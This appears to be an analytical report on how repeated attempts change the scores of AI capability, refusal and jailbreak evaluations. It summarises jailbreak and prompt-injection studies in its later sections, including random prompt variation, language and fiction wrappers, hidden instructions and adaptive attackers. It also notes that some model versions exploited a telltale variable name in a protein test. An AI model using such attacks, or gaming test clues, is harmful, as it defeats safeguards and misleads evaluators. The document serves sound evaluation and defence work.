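AI research falls between hacking and laboratory work in how practical repeated attempts are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic and found it especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success and plenty of feedback, where it can try many ideas and keep the best. METR tentatively thinks that feedback in much real AI research is sparser and more expensive, so a many-attempt score on the measurable tasks would be weaker evidence of the model's ability to do such research.

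#### Operations with several stages

It also matters when an attacker can check progress. Suppose an attack has ten stages and the model completes each one 90% of the time.

| What the attacker can do | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Make one attempt | 35% |
| Repeat the whole attack once if it fails | 58% |
| Check each stage and repeat it once if it fails | 90% |

A tester who counts only attacks the model completes without help between stages may understate what a skilled person could do with it, because that person could notice where the model got stuck and restart it from that stage.

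#### Failures that end the attack

A failed attempt against a live target may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker caught with probability d. The attacker gets another try only after a failure that nobody noticed, which has probability q = (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance of success within k attempts is then

p × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−1)) = p(1 − q^k) / (1 − q).

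If d is zero, this is the usual pass@k. If d is one, it equals p for every k, because no attempts follow the first failure.

A result from April 2026 provides a realistic value for p. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack three times. With p at 30%, the formula gives the following chances.

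| Chance of being caught after each failure | Within 3 attempts | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 61% | 80% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 46% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When half of all failures lead to detection, attempts after the third add almost nothing to the attacker's chance of success. A tester who reports pass@10 for this kind of attack assumes that failed attempts go undetected.

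In Irregular's shorter tests, Astra solved 20 of 22 "atomic" challenges at least once. It succeeded every time at network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, so both unsolved challenges must have been in the remaining category, evasion (avoiding detection), where its average success rate was 52%. An attacker is least likely to get a second chance at evasion, so the average is a better guide to that skill than the 20 out of 22.

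Some long operations allow no failure. An attacker who had to evade detection on five machines in a row, with an independent 52% chance on each, would succeed about 4% of the time (pass^5). Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is the score that suits such operations.

| Use of the model | Can the actor recognise success? | Can the actor retry cheaply? | Can the actor survive failure? | Suitable score |
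|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit against a private copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | pass@k |
| Laboratory advice for a novice | Rarely | No | Usually | pass@1 or consensus |
| AI research with a clear numerical target | Yes | Depends on the computing needed | Yes | pass@k within a fixed budget |
| Breaking into a monitored network | Yes | Yes | Often not | pass@1, or the formula above if d is known |
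| A long operation in which every part must work | Perhaps too late | No | No | pass^k |

### How guessing inflates the score

A model that knows nothing can still get a high pass@k if a task has few possible answers. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 12 guesses is right is 1 − 0.75^12, or 97%. A model that knew every answer would score only three points higher.

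One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 four-option questions on practical knowledge that laboratory workers seldom write down. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 80%. With six attempts per question, random guessing would be expected to exceed that threshold, so pass@k would be almost useless for this test.

Answers in other formats are harder to guess. A virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, lists between four and ten statements per question, and the model must select exactly the true ones. A random selection is right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. Twelve attempts raise these chances to 54% and about 1%, so a single value of k would inflate scores on some questions in the same test far more than on others.

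Clues in the test can make guessing easier. In a protein-design test that OpenAI has since retired, exactly one of five candidate proteins was a true match, but the instructions left this out. Some interim versions of the model inferred it from a variable whose name included "single_true". With that knowledge, a guesser who picks two different proteins has a 40% chance of including the right one, which is above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 30%.

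Exploit tests largely avoid the problem. In ExploitGym, a set of 869 software flaws, the model has to retrieve a secret that is generated during the run and that it can't realistically guess. A model can still succeed by remembering a known flaw. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, but recalled a different one in the same software and used it instead. Either flaw would serve an attacker, but this success is little evidence that the model can exploit flaws it has never read about, and additional attempts give it more chances to remember a useful one. When OpenAI built a version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

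### What counts as one attempt

The number of attempts, k, means little if attempts differ in how much the model can do in each one. In its expert-led tests, OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a problem) in a single run. In half of its ExploitBench runs, Anthropic used software that prompted Mythos 5.1 to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a full exploit. The mean rose from 11.80 to 12.61 flags, although each run still counted as one trial. On MLE-Bench Revised, a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI lets an agent submit up to three solutions in one attempt and see their scores on the hidden test data.

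Time limits also vary. For ExploitGym, Anthropic reports results after two hours and after six, while OpenAI limits tokens but not hours. A two-hour limit favours a fast model, and a token limit favours one that reasons briefly.

A fairer test fixes the total budget and lets the tester divide it in whatever way works best. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time with one million tokens. At least one of four such attempts will then succeed 59% of the time. If one attempt with four million tokens succeeds 70% of the time, the single long attempt is the better use of the budget. If the long attempt succeeds 40% of the time, four short attempts are better. A test that allows only one of these arrangements may miss the more dangerous one.

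The AI Security Institute's results for The Last Ones come close to this approach. They show how many steps each model completed at every level of total token use, up to 100 million. OpenAI's SRE-Bench results also include the total tokens over four attempts. Astra used about a quarter as many as Sol, so four attempts by Astra used roughly as many tokens as one by Sol. Astra's lead is about 31 points at an equal number of attempts (99.2% against 68.7%), but about 43 points at roughly equal tokens (99.2% against 55.9%).

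Some products make several attempts for each request. In 2025, OpenAI offered a "pro" setting for GPT-5 that used parallel computing to improve its answers. OpenAI reran its biology tests in this setting, because parallel computing can raise some scores and the model was already near the High capability threshold for biology. It did not rerun its other safety tests, because it considered the results for the ordinary version to be strong proxies.

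Whether the ordinary version is a good proxy depends on k. If the original tests gave the model many attempts and counted the best, they already covered most of what the parallel setting could add, which pass@1 results do not. A system that compares several answers and returns the best also does part of the user's job of picking out the right answer, so a novice benefits from attempts that they could not have judged. Pass@k is still an upper limit for such a system, because it sometimes chooses the wrong answer, as in the Codex test described earlier.

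### Comparisons with human experts

By late 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed human or expert baselines for the biology tests of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such a baseline is misleading if the model had more attempts than the people. In SecureBio's virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%. If every question had been equally hard for them, and they had made 12 independent attempts at each, they would have answered 95% of the questions correctly at least once. Real experts would mostly repeat their first answer, so 95% is not a sensible baseline, but it shows that a model could appear far better than an expert at pass@12 without knowing more.

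Developers can also derive different thresholds from the same experts' scores. OpenAI uses the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, 31%, while Anthropic uses the average, 22.1%. The choice did not affect the conclusion for Astra, which scored 55.78%, or Mythos 5.1, which scored 58%, because both exceeded both thresholds. A model that scored 25% would have exceeded only Anthropic's threshold.

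Some baselines favour the humans. The 80% threshold on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. The comparable score for the model would be obtained by taking its most common answer across several attempts.

Giving a model and an expert the same number of attempts is the right way to test whether the model knows as much as the expert. It is less suitable for testing what a criminal could do with the model, because cheap retries are part of what makes the model useful to the criminal. For that purpose, it is better to compare what an expert and a model can each achieve for the same money or in the same time. Evaluators who use pass@k for the model should then let the experts check and revise their work within the same limit.

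### Refusals in capability tests

Refusals can lower a model's score on questions it is able to answer. OpenAI's biology tests for the High threshold used a version of Astra that still declined some questions, so OpenAI also reports a score that counts refusals as successes. On the test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored well below the 80% threshold without this adjustment and above it with the adjustment.

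| Treatment of refusals and incomplete safe answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 63.33% |
| Leave them out | 86% |
| Count them as successes | 90.00% |

The true score without refusals should lie between the first and last rows. OpenAI's adjusted score is a deliberate upper limit because it counts every refused question as correct. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its analysis, assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the others. That assumption may not hold if the model refuses the most specialised questions most often. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of its adjusted scores mainly to more frequent refusals, not to greater ability.

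Repeated attempts can remove some of the distortion caused by refusals. If a model refuses a question at random half of the time and otherwise answers correctly, pass@1 is 50% and pass@4 is 94%. But if it always refuses, pass@k is zero for every k. More attempts also give the model more chances to guess correctly, so they are a poor way to correct for refusals on a multiple-choice test.

A helpful-only model addresses the cause directly, but it does not always score higher. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test of how well certain coronaviruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45. OpenAI reports the higher result for the protein test. That is a cautious choice for a safety decision, but it gives the model two chances to do well, so an older model compared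 with it should get the same two chances.

### When every run succeeds

Counting a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds can hide progress between models that sometimes succeed, especially when k is large. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. Both versions would get the same score if one success in those ten attempts counted as solving the task.

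| Score on The Last Ones | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 60% |
| pass@3 | 71% | 97% |
| pass@10 | 100% | 100% |

By December 2026, k made no difference to two models' scores on a much harder test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. For both models, the observed pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are all 100% over the completed runs. If the institute had counted the interrupted run as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 would have been 92%, so testers should decide before they start which runs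 they will exclude.

The reasoning that gave an upper limit after a series of failures also gives a lower limit after twelve successes. With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time. Even at 78%, two attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time, so a tester who cares about pass@k has little reason to run the test again. Reliability is less certain, because at 78% per attempt the chance of five successes in a row is only 29%. An attacker who needs that consistency would want to see more runs.

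The choice of k also matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it failed every time. By the formula for clean records, n failures in n runs are consistent with a pass@n as high as 95%. The result shows that Sol is much weaker than its successors on this network, but it doesn't rule out that an attacker could succeed with it after many attempts.

For the two Astra models, the conditions of the test now matter more than the number of attempts. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, so many attackers could afford to retry. But defenders might stop them after a failed attempt, and this test did not measure that.

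## Testing refusals of harmful requests

The usual score for a refusal test is the average share of harmless responses to plainly worded requests, with no jailbreak. Whether testers collect one response per prompt or several, this average estimates the chance that a single attempt gets a harmless response.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with clearly harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Responses were harmless 94.67% of the time through the API, which developers build on, and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The model is the same in both cases, but claude.ai adds a system prompt, standing instructions that include safety rules, and this cut the harmful share from 5.33% to 0.47%. Some of the flagged responses were partial refusals. In one, the model declined to name a dose for injection but then described how to make an injection safer.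 Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counts such procedural detail as a failure.

OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate" for GPT-6 Astra, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. It built the test around real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, because recent models had scored almost perfectly on an easier set. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent those in average traffic. A 95% score on this test is therefore not comparable to a 95% score on Anthropic's.

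### Two models with the same refusal rate

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent, with 61 malicious prompts such as requests for malware. It ran each prompt ten times, and the model refused in 551 of the 610 runs (90.3%). The 59 failures could have come from as few as six prompts, if five failed every time and one failed nine times, or from as many as 59 prompts that failed once each.

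As with models A and B earlier, the two patterns give very different results when prompts are repeated. The table compares the first case with a model that has the same 9.7% chance of complying with each prompt.

| Attempts at each request | Six prompts cause all the failures | Every prompt fails 9.7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 64% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 9.8% | almost 100% |

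Anthropic has the ten results for each prompt, so it could show which case is closer to the truth by also publishing how many of the 61 prompts failed at least once.

The precision of the average also depends on how failures are spread across prompts. If every run had the same chance of failing, 610 runs would give a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. If a few prompts always fail and the rest never do, running each prompt ten times adds almost no precision, and the margin for malicious requests in general is about 7.4 points, the same as if each of the 61 prompts were run once.

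A test that runs each prompt only once can't distinguish consistent failures from occasional ones. On 112 harmful tasks for an agent that operates a computer, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, which matches 96 of 112. If Anthropic ran each task once, even its own records can't show whether the 16 failures would recur.

### Asking again in the same words

Experiments on small open models suggest that real refusals are a mixture of the two patterns. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 unmodified harmful prompts 20 times each on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the temperature and the random seed. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts produced responses with different labels. The models refused most of the other prompts every time.

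At least one of the 20 responses complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, or 13%. For the median combination among those, an attacker would need two tries on average. This looks like the concentrated pattern, in which a few prompts fail often. The median leaves out the 87% of combinations with no full compliance, so it does not mean that a typical harmful request succeeds on the second try. Twenty runs also miss most rare failures. A prompt with a 1% chance of compliance on each run would produce no compliance in 20 runs about 82% of the time.

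The October 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much single-attempt tests can miss. They gave a small Llama 2 model 50 plain harmful requests, 100 times each. The requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, which the study also used in its main comparison of three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). They kept the temperature at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

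| How the study judged success | Requests that succeeded with one response | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Response contains no listed refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual inspection | not reported | about 42% |

The 0% and 42% results are compatible. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, a chance of only 0.54% would be enough for 42% of requests to succeed at least once in 100 attempts. At that rate, 50 single responses would contain no harmful answer about 76% of the time, so the single-response test was too small to detect the problem reliably.

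The study doesn't report how many of the 100 responses to each request were harmful. A model that gave one harmful answer to each of 21 requests would score the same 42% as a model that gave five to each, although the second would be five times as likely to give a harmful answer to someone who asks once. The repetition test covered only one small model from 2023, so its figures are weak evidence about Fable 5.1 or Astra.

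Even at temperature zero, testing a prompt only a few times can miss failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared 3 runs with 100 runs of about 90 prompts at this setting, on GPT-4o and three open models. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after 100 runs. That share can only fall or stay level as runs accumulate, so a developer can make a model look safer by testing it less.

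### How much depends on the judge

The four judging methods in the study by Nguyen and colleagues gave results from 42% to 100% for the same experiment. The phrase check counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, so incoherent text passes. Even the stricter Qwen3 judge would report successes on half of the requests to a model that never complied if it wrongly flagged 0.7% of responses at random.

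The manual inspection makes this explanation unlikely, because the reviewer mostly agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the cases the judge had flagged. However, the reviewer's judgements were subjective, and Nguyen and colleagues call the 42% an informal observation, so the figure is better evidence that real failures occurred than of their exact number.

No judge in the study was consistently the strictest. Jailbreaks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 63% of the time according to the classifier and 3% according to the Qwen3 judge, but a jailbreak that wrapped requests in science fiction succeeded 0% of the time according to the classifier and 37% according to the Qwen3 judge. Because the gap changes direction, no fixed conversion factor could make results from the two comparable.

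The definition of failure matters as much as the judge's accuracy. Broadwater calculated failure rates for two of the open models under three definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma's failure rate is about four times GPT-OSS's under the first definition, eleven times under the second and two and a half times under the third. A test of misuse should leave out gibberish because it doesn't help a criminal, though it may matter to a company that wants a reliable product.

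A judge model can also label identical responses differently. Larsen found 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B produced five word-for-word identical responses at temperature zero. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for nine of these prompts, probably in part because it was running at its default temperature of 1. A tester who wants to measure variation in the model being tested should first reduce variation in the judge's labels as much as possible.

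### Uses of the single-attempt average

The average failure rate is the right score for estimating how much harm ordinary use will produce. Multiplying it by the number of requests gives the expected number of harmful responses, however the failures are spread over prompts. A million requests like those in Anthropic's test would produce about 53,000 harmful responses through the API, or 4,700 on claude.ai. This estimate works only if the test prompts resemble the requests that users actually send, and OpenAI chose its prompts to be harder than typical requests.

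Averages are also good for comparing versions of a model on the same prompts with the same judge. On the malicious coding prompts, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, a substantial improvement over 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. The older Mythos 5 refused 90.7%, which differs from Mythos 5.1 by only two runs in 610. Averages tend to be stable even when individual results are not. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that repeated runs at temperature zero changed 1.0% to 4.3% of individual verdicts, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Comparisons between system cards are less reliable because both Anthropic and OpenAI revise their tests between releases.

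A refusal rate needs a matching test on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. Anthropic sent its models sensitive but legitimate requests from the same 16 policy areas. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. The claude.ai system prompt removed about nine-tenths of the harmful responses while adding few wrong refusals. OpenAI plots safety and helpfulness on one chart for the same purpose, and Astra improved on its predecessors in both.

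The average rate is a suitable measure of over-refusal because an ordinary user will often give up after one refusal. Asking again helps the user only if the model sometimes answers a prompt it has refused before. The most useful figure to add is therefore the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses every time.

### Safeguards on top of refusals

Developers can object that these figures describe the model alone, while the public uses a product with further safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran their main refusal tests without the classifiers and monitoring they use in production. A low refusal rate would matter less if those safeguards caught the harmful requests the model failed to refuse.

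Classifiers probably help in some areas. Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers achieved the maximum score on Anthropic's test of whether they flag harmful cyber activity. But through the API, Fable 5.1 had a lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, mostly because of requests about illegal substances and, to a lesser extent, disordered eating and targeted violence. A cyber classifier would not help with these topics.

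How much a safeguard helps against repeated attempts also depends on whether its misses are random. If the model that complies with every prompt 9.7% of the time is given a classifier that stops 95% of its harmful answers, the chance of success per attempt falls to about 0.5%. If the classifier misses at random, 38% of requests will still succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If it always stops the answers to 95% of requests and always misses the rest, only 5% will. The classifier's average catch rate doesn't show which case applies, so a developer who relies on it needs to repeat the test with the classifier switched on. Account monitoring could also cut the attempts short, since someone who sends the same refused request 100 times is easy to notice.

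Extra safeguards can also raise over-refusal. Without them, the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless test requests through the API. At launch, Anthropic said that the model's production safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Outside testers triggered them far more often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. These rates don't apply to the average customer, because such benchmarks contain many more sensitive technical questions than everyday use does. But a developer should still measure over-refusal and safety on the same configuration, since it isn't fair to combine the over-refusal rate of the bare model with the safety of the protected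 one.

### A procedure for refusal tests

Testers should sort requests by severity before running the test, because mild requests can dominate an average. In Larsen's data, 89% of the copyright prompts but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of a prompt's 20 responses had the same label. Anthropic reports some areas separately, and the rates differ widely. Through the API, the harmless rate was 99.90% for child safety and 95.69% for disordered eating. Repeated attempts can succeed even at 99.90%. If the remaining 0.1% were spread evenly over all the prompts, 100 attempts at any one prompt would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

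The tester then runs every prompt the same number of times, with the temperature and system prompt that users will get. Broadwater found that estimates of the average failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Larsen recommends as few as three runs at low temperatures for finding a prompt's most common label, but so few runs can miss less common failures. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 15% of the time, its most common label is "refusal", and three runs would show no failure 61% of the time. For severe requests, the tester should choose the number of runs based on how many attempts an attacker could make, using the limits given earlier for clean records.

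The tester records how many runs failed for each prompt and has a person check the flagged responses where failures are rare. The report then gives the average failure rate, the share of prompts that failed at least once, and the number of runs per prompt. An invented example with 60 prompts shows why the report needs both the average and the share.

| Requests | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Average refusal rate | Prompts that failed at least once |
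|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 50 | 99.6% | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Mild | 40 | 50 | 85.5% | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| All | 60 | 50 | 90.2% | 12 of 60 (20%) |

On severe requests, the model does better than the overall 90.2% against someone who asks once, but worse against someone who asks 50 times. The tester should run the harmless requests the same way and report how many the model refused every time.

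## Testing safeguards against attackers who keep trying

Someone determined to get a harmful answer will usually do more than repeat a refused request word for word. They may reword it, try a known jailbreak or study the refusal for hints.

Attackers can repeat an attack in three ways. Resampling means sending the same prompt again and hoping the model's randomness produces a different answer. Random variation means changing the prompt each time without using the results of earlier attempts. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to plan the next attempt.

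### Random variation

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) measured how much random variation helps attackers. Software made small random changes to 159 harmful requests, such as irregular capitalisation, and resubmitted each request until the model complied or the attempts ran out. People then reviewed every response the automated grader flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked once in ordinary wording. With random variations, it complied with 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 89% within 10,000.

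Hughes and colleagues also compared random variation with plain resampling, using 500 attempts per request with each method. The resampling figures below are calculated from the ratios they report.

| Model | Resampling the original request | Random variations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | about 2.5% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 19% | 68% |

A tester who only resampled would have ranked GPT-4o as the safest of the three, although it did much worse than Gemini against simple variations. These models are now about two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the rise in success, but Biroli disputes that fit.

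Repeated attempts count only if they differ. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 100 attempts with one of their attacks were close to one attempt copied 100 times, because the attack used the same text every time and the target model ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. They raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the whole experiment. To catch this problem, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. A low ratio does not always indicate an error, because a filter may return the same refusal whenever it blocks something.

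Their corrected tests compare two defences for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. SAGE has the model judge the request as part of writing its answer. LlamaGuard is a separate classifier that screens the request first. Each defence faced 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests.

| Defence | Attempts stopped | Requests broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 12 of 100 |
| LlamaGuard | 95.6% | 10 of 100 |

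SAGE let through about 20 of the 10,000 attempts and LlamaGuard about 440, but SAGE's failures were spread over 12 requests and LlamaGuard's over only ten. SAGE is therefore far safer against someone who tries once, though it has no advantage against someone who tries 100 times.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of SAGE's weakness to the model making its safety decision while it generates the answer. Each attempt therefore gives the attacker a new random decision as well as a new answer. They recommend a separate screening step that always makes the same decision about the same text, but they did not measure its cost or how often it would block harmless requests.

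They also graded how useful the successful answers were. In their worst result for SAGE, on Llama-3.1-8B, 67 of 100 requests produced at least one harmful answer, but only 24 produced an answer with practically useful details. A many-attempt score can therefore overstate the danger if the grader accepts vague answers.

### Attackers who learn from failure

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They chose an attack to suit each defence and used feedback to improve it. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

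Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that use special instructions to keep an agent on its task, had attack success rates as low as 1% against a fixed set of known attacks. An automated search for attacks raised the rates to more than 95%. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Some defences did slightly better. A filter called PIGuard let 71% of attacks through. MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions, let 76% through, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

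Fixed tests mislead because developers can design or train a defence around the attacks in the test. A real attacker sees the defence first and then looks for something it does not cover. Results also depend on how the attacker repeats attempts. Hughes and colleagues used 10,000 random variations per request and got harmful answers to 52% of requests from a model protected by circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt such answers. Nasr and colleagues used an attack trained through reinforcement learning and reached a 100% success rate against the same type of defence, although their set-up was not identical.

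These rates show whether a defence withstands a well-resourced attacker. They do not measure the chance of success within a fixed budget, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not limit the attackers' computing power. Their human results come from an online competition in which more than 500 people collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human figure is in effect the best result from hundreds of people, and a typical participant would have done worse. It is still relevant to a public chatbot, because one skilled person can share a jailbreak with everyone else.

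*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, limited AI attackers to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker could learn from earlier responses, but the defending model started afresh each round. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds.

Learning may explain only part of that increase. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 rounds would produce at least one success 14% of the time. A tester can measure the effect of learning by comparing the adaptive attacker with one who starts from scratch on each of 15 attempts.

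Results also depend on which attackers are used. Three AI attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Averages also hid weaknesses in specific scenarios, which an attacker who can choose the scenario will exploit. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

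### Four kinds of score for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, scores resistance to attack in four ways.

| Test | What the attacker does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks | Sends prompts written in advance | Share of attacks refused |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | Responds to the model's answers | Whether the model withstands all n attacks |
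| OpenAI's prompt injection test | Hides instructions in outside content | Share of queries in which the model resists: 99.79% |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection test | Uses attacks collected in public competitions | Chance of at least one success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts: 8.5% within 15 |

The last two scores are compatible, although one looks much more reassuring. A model that resists 99.79% of queries fails on 0.21% of them. If every query had that same chance of failure, an attacker would have a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 19% chance in 100. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, also used different attacks, selected from competition entries.

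Both tests show a clear improvement over earlier models, but by different amounts. In OpenAI's test, the failure rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold reduction. In Gray Swan's test, the chance of a breach within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5%, about a threefold reduction. The number of attempts alone would explain some of this difference. As attempts accumulate, the chance of at least one failure approaches 100% for both models, so the ratio between them shrinks.

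Another limitation of the fixed jailbreak test is that OpenAI generated the prompts by instructing attacker models to break earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. A new model can look better on such a test merely because nobody has yet written attacks for it. OpenAI partly addresses this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it did not use in training Astra, and by testing against adaptive attackers.

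The four tests also differ in safeguards. OpenAI ran both jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, whereas Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Even so, the card is more informative about persistent attackers than some earlier cards. VentureBeat noted in early 2026 that Anthropic had published prompt injection results by number of attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, but that OpenAI had not done so for GPT-5.2, nor Google for Gemini 3.

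### Anthropic's results by attempt and by scenario

Anthropic's February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 show how an improvement can disappear when attackers keep trying. An adaptive attacker from Gray Swan tried to hijack models operating a computer through its graphical interface. The table gives the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
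|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Off | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | On | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | On | 9.7% | 57.1% |

Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 was much safer than Opus 4.5 against a single attempt but no safer against 200. If every scenario had the same 17.8% chance of a successful attack on each attempt, 200 attempts would have broken nearly all of them, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later tests of this kind. Each scenario would then account for about seven percentage points.

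In a separate coding test, attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate even after 200 attempts. Anthropic cautions that the attacker in the computer-use test was unusually strong and that the model always encountered the hidden instructions, so attacks would probably succeed less often in real use.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports coding tests against a stronger attacker. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with and without probes that check incoming content for hidden instructions. All three models below used extended thinking.

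| Model | Successful attempts, probes off | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes off | Scenarios broken, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes therefore help a great deal against someone who can plant one malicious file and must wait for an agent to read it, but make little difference against someone who can test 200 versions on the same scenario unnoticed.

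The strength of the attacks can matter as much as the number of attempts. An earlier version of the same attacker had succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 without probes and had broken 31 scenarios. Attacks from Gray Swan's collection of competition attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 at a rate of 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Those attacks had worked on other models, but nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1. The stronger coding attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios Anthropic used in the test, an advantage that real attackers would seldom have.

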